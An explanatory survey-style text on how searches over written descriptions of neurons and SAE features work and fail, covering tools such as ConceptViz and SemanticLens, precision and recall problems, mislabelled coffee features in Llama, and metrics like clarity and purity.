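A one-word query is often ambiguous. "Interest" could mean the interest on a loan, a hobby or someone's attention. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool that uses a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest a clearer query. The tool searches Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, using text-embedding-3-large embeddings with all 3,072 numbers.

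In one example, a user types "plant", and the tool suggests "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The longer query makes clear that the user means vegetation, not a factory. The user accepts the suggestion and eventually finds a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". Someone interested in power plants would have to reject the suggestion, so the rewriting only helps if the user reads it.

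The tool also charts the similarity scores of the 2,000 best matches for both the original query and the suggested one. The user in the example chose the suggestion after seeing that it had more high-scoring matches. This is a poor reason to prefer a query, because many descriptions contain stock phrases such as "references to" or "words related to", and a query that contains the same phrases will be more similar to those descriptions, whatever their subject.

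Another invented embedding has three numbers, one each for plants, sport and the stock phrasing "words related to". The description "words related to plants" becomes (1, 0, 1), and "words related to sport" becomes (0, 1, 1).

| Query | Vector | Similarity to the plant description | Similarity to the sport description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plant" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| "words related to plants" | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |

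Both scores rise, but the gap between the right description and the wrong one shrinks from 0.71 to 0.5. A real embedding model would give the stock phrase less weight than this. Still, higher scores don't show that the new query picks out the right features better. To judge that, the user has to compare the lists of descriptions the two queries return.

### Ranking the layers

An SAE learns the features of a single place in the model, so covering a whole model takes many SAEs. ConceptViz uses one for each of Gemma-2-2b's 26 layers, each with 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. The user can only explore one layer at a time, so the tool recommends layers that seem closely related to the query.

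It first ranks all the features in the model by similarity to the query. It then counts how many of the top 10 come from each layer, and ranks the layers by that count. It does the same for the top 100 and the top 1,000, and averages each layer's three ranks:

AvgRank(layer) = (rank for top 10 + rank for top 100 + rank for top 1,000) / 3

The best layer is the one with the lowest average. Suppose three layers have the following counts, and every other layer ranks below them each time:

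| Layer | In the top 10 | In the top 100 | In the top 1,000 | Ranks | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 90 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 3 | 31 | 120 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 2 | 12 | 140 | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 |

The tool would recommend layer 11, even though layer 4 has half of the ten best matches. Li and colleagues want to balance a few very close matches against a larger number of loosely related ones, and layer 11 does fairly well on both. A user who needs only the single best feature would probably do better to start with layer 4.

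Averaging ranks also discards the size of the differences. If layer 20 had 600 of the top 1,000 instead of 140, its AvgRank would still be 2.33. The top 10 also can't distinguish most layers from one another, because ten features can come from at most ten of the 26 layers, so at least 16 layers have none.

A high rank means only that a layer has many features with matching descriptions. This could be because the model processes the concept in that layer. It could also be because the layer's SAE split the concept into many narrow features, or because the layer's features were easier for the explainer to describe.

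Once the user picks a layer, ConceptViz shows its features on a two-dimensional map, with the best matches highlighted and the query marked by a pin. It groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user zooms in, and labels each cluster with typical words from its descriptions. This lets the user notice related features that they didn't name in the query. But reducing 3,072 numbers to two distorts the distances between points on the map. One person who tried the tool said the map didn't always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

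That person was one of 12 students who tested ConceptViz. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. Their tasks included finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". On a five-point scale, they gave the query tool an average of 4.50 for usefulness and the layer recommendations 4.58. The students liked the tool, but it's unclear whether it led them to the right features, because Li and colleagues didn't check their choices against a known answer or have them try another tool for comparison.

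### Searching exemplars instead of descriptions

The methods so far compare a query with a unit's written description. *SemanticLens* instead compares the query directly with the unit's exemplars. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues developed it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) for models that classify images, where the exemplars are pictures.

For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most strongly and crop each one to the part that matters for the activation. They then embed the cropped images with a version of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" get similar vectors. The neuron's own vector v is the average over its n exemplars:

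v = (1/n) × (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(xₙ))

F(x) is the embedding of exemplar x. Averaging helps because the neuron's exemplars share a subject but usually not a background, so the backgrounds tend to cancel out. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 30 exemplars were enough for the average to stabilize.

To search, Dreyer and colleagues embed the query as q and score each neuron by

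score = cos(q, v) − cos(q₀, v)

where q₀ is the embedding of an empty query, such as the phrase "a photo of" with nothing after it. The subtraction corrects for neurons that are slightly similar to everything. Suppose one neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.28 to the empty query, and another has 0.26 and 0.15. The first neuron would win on plain similarity. After the subtraction, the scores are 0.02 and 0.11, and the second neuron wins.

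Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet50 image classifier for "person" and found, among others, a neuron that responds to hijabs and one that responds to dark skin. The classifier used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, which could be a fairness problem. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over a picture. Earlier researchers had found such neurons mostly by chance.

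Skipping the description means no explainer can misread the exemplars, and the result doesn't depend on which of several possible wordings ended up in the database. The query can be an image as well as text, which is useful for things that are hard to put into words. Neurons from different models can also share one space, so a user can search for a concept in several models at once.

The method still depends on the exemplars, and therefore on which data the researchers ran through the model. It also needs an embedding model suited to the subject. To study a skin cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP made for images of skin lesions. A general embedding model might embed different kinds of lesions too similarly for the search to distinguish them.

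Averaging is a problem for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Suppose half of a neuron's exemplars are about one subject and half about another, and the embeddings of the two subjects are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The average points halfway between them and has a cosine similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 to each. With five such subjects, the similarity falls to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A neuron like the one in GPT-2 XL with five groups of exemplars could therefore rank below many neurons only loosely related to the query. Storing a separate vector for each group of exemplars would avoid this but make the database larger.

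For language models, the exemplars are texts, so an ordinary text embedding model could place them in the same space as the query. This would probably work well for units that respond to a subject, but it would work badly for units like the Llama neuron that responds to the letters "ab". Its exemplars could be about almost anything, so their average embedding would not be close to any sensible query. A written description can state what the exemplars have in common even when they share no subject.

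### How many results to keep

A search that returns the k most similar descriptions always returns k results, even if none of them is a good match. If a database has no unit for fourteenth-century Mongolian tax law, a search for it will return units for Mongolia, medieval history and taxes. Each looks like a partial match, so the user may conclude that the model represents the concept, even though the search hasn't shown that it does.

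A fixed k also limits precision for concepts with few relevant units and recall for concepts with many. With k = 500, if only 20 units in the database are relevant to a concept, precision can't exceed 20/500 = 0.04. If 2,000 units are relevant, recall can't exceed 500/2,000 = 0.25.

The alternative is to set a *similarity threshold* and return every unit that scores above it, say above 0.5. The search can then return thousands of units for a broad concept and none for an absent one. The threshold is hard to choose because a cosine similarity has no fixed meaning. A score of 0.5 may be high for one embedding model and ordinary for another, and the score can also depend on how the user words the query. In the example with plants and sport, a threshold of 0.4 would exclude the sport description for the query "plant" but include it for "words related to plants".

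One solution is to set the threshold relative to a baseline. Dreyer and colleagues give a neuron a label only if the neuron is more similar to the label than to an empty text, so a search can return no neurons. They found more than a hundred neurons for dogs in the ResNet50 but none for Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle, and concluded that the model hadn't learned those breeds. That conclusion may be too strong, because the embedding model could be bad at telling breeds apart, or the ResNet50 could represent a breed with a combination of neurons, none of which matches it alone.

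A search over written descriptions could get a similar baseline by running many unrelated queries through the database and recording the highest score for each. If the best match for a new query scores no higher than these highest scores usually are, the database probably has no good description of the concept. The unrelated queries should be similar in length and style to the new one, because wording affects the scores.

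A search can also apply a threshold to the quality of the descriptions instead of their similarity to the query. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a search over SAE features of SigLIP, an image model. Before embedding the descriptions, the researchers discarded every feature whose best description failed either of two tests. One test checks whether new images made to fit the description activate the feature. The search then found features that seem to respond to depth and perspective. Earlier work had reported such features only in DINOv2, another model. Removing bad descriptions should improve precision, but it also lowers recall, because a relevant unit with a bad description can no longer be found.

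Another option is to choose k separately for each concept by testing how many units it takes to detect that concept. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does this for SAE features of SDXL, an image-generation model. The method starts with generated pictures of the concept and marks which parts of each picture show it. It ranks the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is in those parts than in pictures of other things. It then trains a simple classifier to recognise the marked parts from the top k features alone, and looks for the smallest k that makes this classifier at least 95% as accurate as one that uses every feature. If the full classifier is right 90% of the time, for example, the smaller one has to be right at least 85.5% of the time. Because k can be at most 64 and each test halves the range of possible values, the search needs only about six classifiers.

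This gives k a clear meaning, but it requires labelled examples and the model's activations, while a search over descriptions needs neither. It also doesn't entirely solve the problem of absent concepts, because the method returns 64 features even when no k up to 64 reaches the target. The target can also be too low. Suppose the concept covers 20% of the area of the pictures, and the full classifier is right only 84% of the time because the features carry little information about the concept. The target is then 79.8%, but a classifier that always answers "not the concept" is right 80% of the time, so a single useless feature could pass.

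## Wrong results: units whose description matches but whose activity does not

A search can return a unit whose description matches the query even though the unit is inactive on most texts about the concept, or just as active on texts about other things. If results are judged by activity, such units lower the search's precision. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for such units among the features that a search for one everyday word would return.

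### The coffee features of Llama 3.1 8B

They used SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, along with Neuronpedia's descriptions of the features. Over 150 of the descriptions mention "coffee", or about five per layer.

Every one of these features was active on at least one token in a set of coffee words run through the model. By that very loose standard, a keyword search for "coffee" has perfect precision. But many of the features respond to much less than their descriptions suggest. One described as "words related to coffee" was active on only two of the words, "frappuccino" and "arabica". Only five of the features were active on "macchiato".

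Some features did match their descriptions. The best example is feature 9463 in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a paragraph about a café, it was active on "coffee", "espresso" and nearby words, but missed a few specialist terms such as "portafilter". It was also active on coffee words in German and Japanese translations of the paragraph. Ronge and colleagues then wrote 16 sentences at four levels of closeness to coffee, starting with unrelated subjects such as quantum physics. The feature's average and maximum activations rose with each level of closeness. Features for more abstract things, such as expressions of regret or phrases like "would have", also behaved as described.

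We can't tell from the study how common the failures are, because Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, from one model and one set of SAEs, and tested most of them on a paragraph or a few phrases. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical uses shouldn't have failures that are this easy to find. That is reasonable for those uses, but a researcher who only wants a starting point can tolerate many wrong results if they are easy to spot.

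### Units that respond to letters or to a word

Feature 30028 in layer 29 has the description "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff". Llama has a single token for "coffee" but splits some other words into pieces, one of which is "coff". In a test paragraph, the feature was active on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues greatly weakened it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin".

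The explainer's exemplars were probably mostly about coffee, since people write about coffee far more often than about coffins. Something similar may have happened with a feature described as "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", which is also active on "morsel" and "morals".

Other units respond to a word in all its senses. One feature's description is "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it is just as active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. A search for "danger" could return this feature, but the feature would probably be inactive on a text about dangerous chemicals that doesn't use the word "exposure".

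Users can sometimes rule out a feature by reading its description. For example, a feature in layer 1 has the description "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". The description of the well-behaved feature in layer 18 doesn't show that it too responds partly to spelling, but it is active on part of the nonsense string "njowdcoffeekd".

### Plotting activation against similarity

To find errors like these, a user has to think of the right test sentence, and few people looking for coffee features would think of coffins. ConceptViz, the search tool described in the previous section, has a plot that can help. The plot shows excerpts that activate a feature to different degrees. Each excerpt is a point, with its rank by cosine similarity to the feature's description on the horizontal axis and its rank by the feature's highest activation in the excerpt on the vertical axis. If the description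 is good, the two rankings roughly agree, so the points lie near the diagonal.

Here are invented figures for the neuron from earlier sections that responds to a colon between two numbers but has the description "Bible verses":

| Excerpt | Activation | Similarity to "Bible verses" | Activation rank | Similarity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John 3:16 is her favourite verse | 10 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
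| The train leaves at 9:30 | 8 | 0.08 | 2 | 5 |
| The home side won 3:2 | 7 | 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| The priest read from the Gospel | 0.2 | 0.55 | 4 | 2 |
| He knew the psalm by heart | 0.1 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
| Used cars are getting cheaper | 0 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 |

The train and the football score appear towards the upper left of the plot, where activation is high and similarity is low, because these texts activate the neuron but the description leaves them out. The Gospel and the psalm appear towards the lower right, because the description covers them but they hardly activate the neuron.

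Li and colleagues give a real example, the "references to plants and plant-related topics" feature that a user found in the previous section. Its points mostly follow the diagonal, but one excerpt, in which "plant" means a factory, has high activation and low similarity. The user then tried other sentences and concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant", although it also has botanical associations.

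The plot can only reveal errors that show up in its excerpts. If no excerpt had mentioned a factory, the plant feature would have looked fine. The plot can also make a good description look bad if it describes spelling rather than a subject, because embeddings mostly reflect subject matter.

### Descriptions with the wrong scope

Some descriptions are too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of tests for descriptions, gives the example of a feature described as "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years' experience under your belt. A search for "clothing" could return this feature, though it has nothing to do with clothes.

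Descriptions can also be unclear about how much they cover. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. Another explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Anyone measuring a search's precision has to settle such questions first, and two people who settle them differently could get different results.

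The opposite error is a description that is much too narrow. A feature in layer 15 of Llama is described as "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", but it is active on 96.67% of tokens. Ronge and colleagues list five more features that are active on over 90% of tokens, including one for "accountability and oversight in institutional settings". They don't know why these features are active so often.

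The 96.67% includes tokens on which the feature is only faintly active, so the feature could still be much more active on texts about climate change than on others. But anyone who took any activity in this feature as a sign of the concept would find climate change in nearly every text. A search tool could easily filter out this error by recording how often each feature is active and hiding those active on more than, say, 10% of tokens.

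Thresholds set relative to a feature's maximum activation can also mislead, because some features reach their maximum only on the special marker that opens every text. A feature described as "monetary values and financial information" has an activation of 156 there, and such peaks can be orders of magnitude higher than a feature's activations on ordinary words. A user who counts this feature as active only above half its maximum might never find it active on the words of a text about money.

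### Hidden dependence on context

A description usually names a subject, but a unit may also require particular words around that subject to activate. Feature 7546 in layer 18 of Llama is described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it is inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It responds mainly to whatever follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison".

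This feature seems to match its description perfectly when tested on "cup of coffee", but seems not to work at all on "coffee" alone. The error only becomes clear when the tester keeps "cup of" and changes the drink.

Huang and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 XL. A neuron described as "days of the week" responds to days that follow the word "on". It is inactive on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence but active on "Google" and "Facebook" in phrases like "on Google".

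A feature whose activity depends on context can still be a correct result. A feature in layer 17 of Llama, described as covering coffee's "origins, effects, and cultural significance", is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This behavior fits the description well, but a test using single words would have missed it.

### Several features for one concept

An SAE with more features tends to divide concepts more finely, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Ronge and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which an SAE with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, an SAE with 4 million had two, and an SAE with 34 million had eleven.

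After a split, a search returns several features for a concept, and each may respond to only part of it. This does little harm if the descriptions show how the parts differ. To test whether they do, Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten words or phrases to fit the description of each of the five coffee features in layer 18. They then measured how strongly each feature responded to each list.

Some features have larger activations than others on every input, so each feature's activations were divided by that feature's maximum, and the results were rescaled within each list before being added up. If the descriptions are informative, each list should get its highest score from the feature it was written for.

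| List written for | Examples from the list | Score of the matching feature | Highest score | Feature with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Merlot, flat white | 0.48 | 3.38 | coffee-related experiences |
| coffee and related terms | caffeine, French press | 2.02 | 2.02 | the matching one |
| coffee-related experiences | first sip, steaming mug | 0.86 | 1.81 | cafés and coffee culture |
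| cafés and coffee culture | barista, latte art | 4.18 | 4.18 | the matching one |
| coffee's cultural significance | espresso diplomacy, daily grind | 1.09 | 4.16 | coffee and related terms |

The matching feature came first for two of the five lists. If every feature were equally likely to come first, we would expect one match on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. So the result is hardly better than chance, although five lists are too few to show that the descriptions are useless.

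The lists may also partly explain these results. The list for cultural significance is full of phrases like "Coffee as ritual", so it's not surprising that the general coffee feature responded most. The drinks feature responds to a drink only when words like "cup of" come before it, and its list contains only bare names.

The mix-up matters to someone who searches for "the cultural significance of coffee" and trusts the top result. It hardly affects a search for "coffee", because most of the five features respond to many coffee terms.

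Features with identical descriptions can behave differently. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, are all described as "references to coffee". The first two are active on and around coffee terms, while the third responds to "coff". They also have different effects when strengthened. A search over descriptions would rank the three arbitrarily.

Testing similar features on borderline examples can show how they differ. In another example from Li and colleagues, a user found two related features that were active on superhero names. One was described as "references to superhero characters and their narratives". The other was also active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that the first feature was for heroes in general and the second for characters from entertainment franchises.

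### Early measurements on GPT-2 XL

Examples show how descriptions go wrong but not how often. In the survey by Feldhus and Kopf, ten studies judge descriptions by simulation scores, while six directly compare a unit's activity on texts that fit the description with its activity on texts that don't.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in 2023. They sampled 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence containing each one. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those strings fit the explanation.

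On average, 64% of the texts that fit an explanation activated its neuron, and 50% of the texts that activated the neuron fit the explanation. These are the precision and recall of a single explanation, not of a search. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for randomly assigned explanations. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 78%, while the others had 62%.

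When a neuron was active on texts outside its explanation, those texts usually had no clear connection with the explanation but did have something in common with each other, as we'd expect if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Huang and colleagues also inspected 100 explanations by hand and found at least 6 errors involving opposites. For example, a neuron described as responding to "small or minor changes" was about equally active on big ones.

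The simulation scores didn't predict which explanations would do well (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly because all 300 explanations had high scores to begin with, and partly because the simulation test, like Transluce's, used only five random texts per neuron. For example, an explanation might list the years 2000 and 2001 when the neuron responds only to 2000. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five texts reveals the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

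Another experiment by Huang and colleagues is close to an actual description search. For each explanation, they took the N neurons with the most similar explanations and trained a simple classifier on those neurons' activations to predict whether a text fit the explanation. They did the same with N random neurons from one layer.

| Number of neurons | F1, similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
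|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Choosing neurons by explanation helped a lot when the classifier used one neuron but made almost no difference when it used 16, probably because information about a concept is spread over so many neurons that a classifier can recognise the concept from almost any 16. A classifier's success with a retrieved set is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right units.

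Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect the model's answers, by copying activations between prompts as in their example with years. They used two tasks for each of six common concepts, such as numbers and locations. One task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as random ones, though they did so somewhat more often on numbers. Neurons chosen because they were active on the concept's words and not on other words changed the answer far more often on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

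Searching the 2023 explanations was therefore little better than picking neurons at random for someone who wanted to edit GPT-2 XL. The model was already old at the time, and later pipelines produce better descriptions, so these figures don't apply to current databases. However, the finding that a description can have a high simulation score and still contain large errors still holds.

### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

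Puri and colleagues tested newer descriptions, including Transluce's, with three scores based on activity. (A fourth concerns the unit's effect on the output.)

*Clarity* measures whether someone could use the description to write texts that activate the unit. A language model writes texts to fit the description, and the test compares them with ordinary texts:

clarity = |2P − 1|

P is the probability that a randomly chosen text written from the description activates the unit more than a randomly chosen ordinary text. If P is 0.9, clarity is 0.8. If P is 0.5, the description is no help and clarity is 0.

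*Responsiveness* uses the same formula but only ordinary texts. A language model labels each text by whether it expresses the concept, and the test discards borderline cases. *Purity* uses the same labeled texts but measures whether the concept accounts for the strongest activations. It is the *average precision*, which is calculated by ranking the texts from highest to lowest activation, finding the share of texts that express the concept from the top of the ranking down to each concept text, and averaging these shares.

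Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly when a concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 500 texts cite Bible verses. Our colon neuron is most active on 20 texts that contain clock times, then on the 10 with Bible verses, and least active on the remaining 470. A Bible text beats a non-Bible text in 470 of 490 comparisons, so P is about 0.96 and responsiveness is about 0.92. But the Bible texts rank 21st to 30th, so the share of Bible texts among those ranked so far is 1/21 at the first one and only 10/30 at the tenth. Purity, the average of the ten shares, is about 0.21. The low purity reflects that someone who took strong activity as a sign of Bible verses would usually be wrong, which the high responsiveness hides.

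Puri and colleagues applied the tests to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Transluce's descriptions. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, but worse purity. So sorting search results by simulation score would not remove neurons that also respond to other things.

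Puri and colleagues also wrote their own descriptions of these neurons, which scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. They suggest that Transluce's explainer did worse because it was trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. This may be right, but the comparison favours their descriptions because they had used the tests to improve their prompt. They also selected test texts by the size of the activation, regardless of sign. Transluce describes positive and negative activations separately, so some of the apparent impurity may come from texts covered by a neuron's other description.

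For Gemma-2-2b, they compared neurons with SAE features from the same layer:

| Units | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | their own | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| features, SAE with about 16,000 | their own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| features, SAE with about 65,000 | their own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| features, SAE with about 16,000 | Neuronpedia's | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
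| features, SAE with about 65,000 | Neuronpedia's | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Features had higher purity than neurons, as we'd expect if they respond to fewer unrelated things. Their clarity was lower, often because their descriptions were close to the right concept but imprecise, as with the "belt" feature. Its responsiveness and purity are high, probably because many of the ordinary texts that mention a belt came from the feature's strongest activations, where "belt" is part of the expression. But its clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts writes about the kind people wear.

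The larger SAE had lower scores throughout. Puri and colleagues think its features represent finer distinctions, which are harder for an explainer to put into words. This fits the coffee study, where the descriptions of five features in one layer did not distinguish them.

Average purity also varied across four layers of Gemma's neurons, from 0.43 in layer 12 to 0.61 in layer 20, but Puri and colleagues had tuned their prompt on layer 20. Two descriptions that match a query equally well can therefore differ in reliability if they come from different layers.

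### Features with gaps

Any of these tests can fail because the description is wrong or because the unit is unreliable, so that even a perfect description of its exemplars would not predict when it is active. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated the second cause by not using descriptions.

Researchers gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 similar texts. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new texts that activate it. Adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, which the researchers attributed to descriptions that were too general.

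Most features did well, but some that were easy to interpret were inactive on many of the new texts. In an SAE with about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (1.7%) on at most a fifth. A user could read the exemplars for one of these features, confirm that the description fits them, and still have a feature that is usually inactive when the concept comes up.

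Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were similar to the exemplars by asking human judges, who didn't know where each text came from. The judges rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its exemplars, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so poor imitations can explain few of the failures.

The figure could be higher than 6% for the whole SAE. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active fairly often and stayed active on short excerpts, which excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Rare features and those that depend on a long context could well be less reliable.

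Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about 1 million. One possible reason is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, so when an "algebra" feature is active, the SAE can leave the "math" feature off. A search for "math" would then return a feature with a sensible description and convincing exemplars that is inactive on texts about algebra.

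## Missed results: relevant units that the search does not return

A user can catch a wrong result by checking it, but a missed unit never appears in the list. A relevant unit can be missing because the database doesn't contain it, because its description doesn't name the concept, or because it ranks below the cutoff. Recall is therefore a product of three shares:

recall = coverage × naming × ranking

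- *Coverage* is the share of the model's relevant units that are in the database.
- *Naming* is the share of those units whose description names the concept.
- *Ranking* is the share of the named units that make it into the top k.

Suppose a model has 100 units that respond to Bible verses. The database holds 80 of them, 48 of those 80 have descriptions that mention the Bible or something equivalent, and the search returns 24 of those 48 in its top k results. Recall is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24.

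The earlier examples included only relevant units that are in the database, which is the same as setting coverage to 1. "Relevant" here means relevant by activation. If it meant relevant by description, naming would always be 1, and the formula would leave out every unit with a bad description.

The formula also assumes that the search never retrieves a unit whose description doesn't name the concept. This isn't quite true of embedding search, which can return a unit described as "verses of the Quran" that also responds to Bible verses. If the search returned 4 of the 32 unnamed units in the example this way, recall would be 0.28.

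Because recall is a product, the other factors limit how much improving any one of them can help. In the example, perfect ranking would raise recall from 0.24 to only 0.48, because the other 52 units are either missing from the database or described as something else.

### Units that are not in the database

Transluce's database has every MLP neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but databases of SAE features often have gaps. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) looked for features of Google's Gemma 3 models that track how strongly people associate a noun with things like emotion, taste or time. They compared activations with human ratings, without using descriptions. For most kinds of association, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings.

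Many of these best features weren't on Neuronpedia, which hosted only layers 9, 16, 22 and 29. Chlapanis and colleagues had to list the best ones they could find there instead:

| Association | Correlation with ratings | Description of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| senses | 0.58 | edible foods and taste |
| one's own movement | 0.43 | forceful or momentous events |
| emotions and inner states | 0.65 | emotional and motivational states |
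| social life | 0.38 | family and kinship |
| time | 0.37 | outcomes, advantages and setbacks |

The descriptions are shortened from ones that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the study. A search for "time" would miss the last feature even though it is in the database. However, its correlation is 0.37, so it may not count as a time feature.

The hosted layers weren't a representative sample, either. In the smaller Gemma model, the number of candidate features (those active just before at least five nouns from the same category) jumped in the final layer, which Neuronpedia didn't host. A user wouldn't notice the missing layers from the search results, because a search of four layers fills the page just as a search of every layer would.

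A concept can also be missing because the SAE never learned a feature for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model can list them all. Rarer concepts need larger SAEs, but as the previous section showed, features in larger SAEs tend to have worse descriptions and more gaps in their activity.

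Searching a neuron database as well won't necessarily find what a feature search misses. The same researchers compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The neurons may still carry the same information as a group, but a user would have to find the whole group.

Some features are in the database but have no description, so they count towards coverage even though a search of descriptions cannot return them. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) ranked the features of a Gemma 3 SAE by how strongly and consistently they were active on two sets of training data for chat models. The same four features ranked highest on both sets. On Neuronpedia, one of the four had no description, and three, including that one, had no recorded activations to check a description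 against.

The remaining feature was described as "numbers after quotes", but in its exemplars it was active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". A search for "contractions" would probably miss it. Four features are far too few to estimate how common such gaps are. Neuronpedia lets users generate missing descriptions, but Swift and Psounis call the cost a barrier.

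### Descriptions that leave out weaker activations

An explainer given only the excerpts that activate a unit most strongly can't describe what the unit does at lower activations. It isn't always clear which excerpts an explainer was given. *Circuit Insights* (2025) found no detailed documentation of how Neuronpedia's descriptions were made, and assumes they follow the method of Bills and colleagues, which uses the top-activating excerpts.

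One feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is strongly active on transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A description based only on its strong activations would leave out the mechanical instructions, so a search for "assembly instructions" would miss the feature.

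Descriptions that leave out a feature's weak activations may not miss much. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that a feature's largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour and that very weak ones probably don't mean much. The argument is less convincing for neurons, because Choi and colleagues found that neurons with high attributions were sometimes active below the range their descriptions cover.

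One possible remedy is to write descriptions from weaker activations as well. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tested this on neurons of GPT-2 XL, using five descriptions per neuron from different parts of its activation range. The score is the probability P from the clarity test in the previous section, so 0.5 is chance.

| Excerpts used for the descriptions | Average score |
|---|---|
| strongest 1% | 0.65 |
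| strongest quarter | 0.65 |
| second-strongest quarter | 0.55 |
| third-strongest quarter | 0.56 |
| weakest quarter | 0.53 |
| none (descriptions of other neurons, reassigned at random) | 0.52 |

Below the strongest quarter, the descriptions were hardly better than descriptions of other neurons. The weaker activations may have no common theme. Or they may have one, but texts on that theme activate the neuron so slightly that the test can't distinguish them from ordinary texts. Adding such descriptions to a database would probably produce many wrong results for each missed unit it recovered.

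In the first two rows, sampling from the whole strongest quarter gave descriptions as good as those from the strongest 1%, so an explainer could use excerpts from well beyond the top 20 without doing worse on this test.

### Units with several meanings

If a unit has several meanings but its description gives only one, searches for the others miss it. For example, the invented colon neuron responds to both clock times and Bible verses, but a search for "clock times" misses it because its description is "Bible verses".

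Listing all of a unit's meanings in one description isn't a good solution. Like an average over unrelated exemplars, the description's embedding probably wouldn't be close to any one of the meanings, so the unit could rank below many that are only loosely related to the query.

A better solution is to store several descriptions per unit, each with its own embedding, and to rank the unit by its best match:

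score(unit) = the largest of cos(q, d₁), cos(q, d₂), …

If the colon neuron had separate descriptions for "Bible verses" and "clock times", it would score 1 for both queries. But every extra description is another chance for a false match, so poor ones reduce precision.

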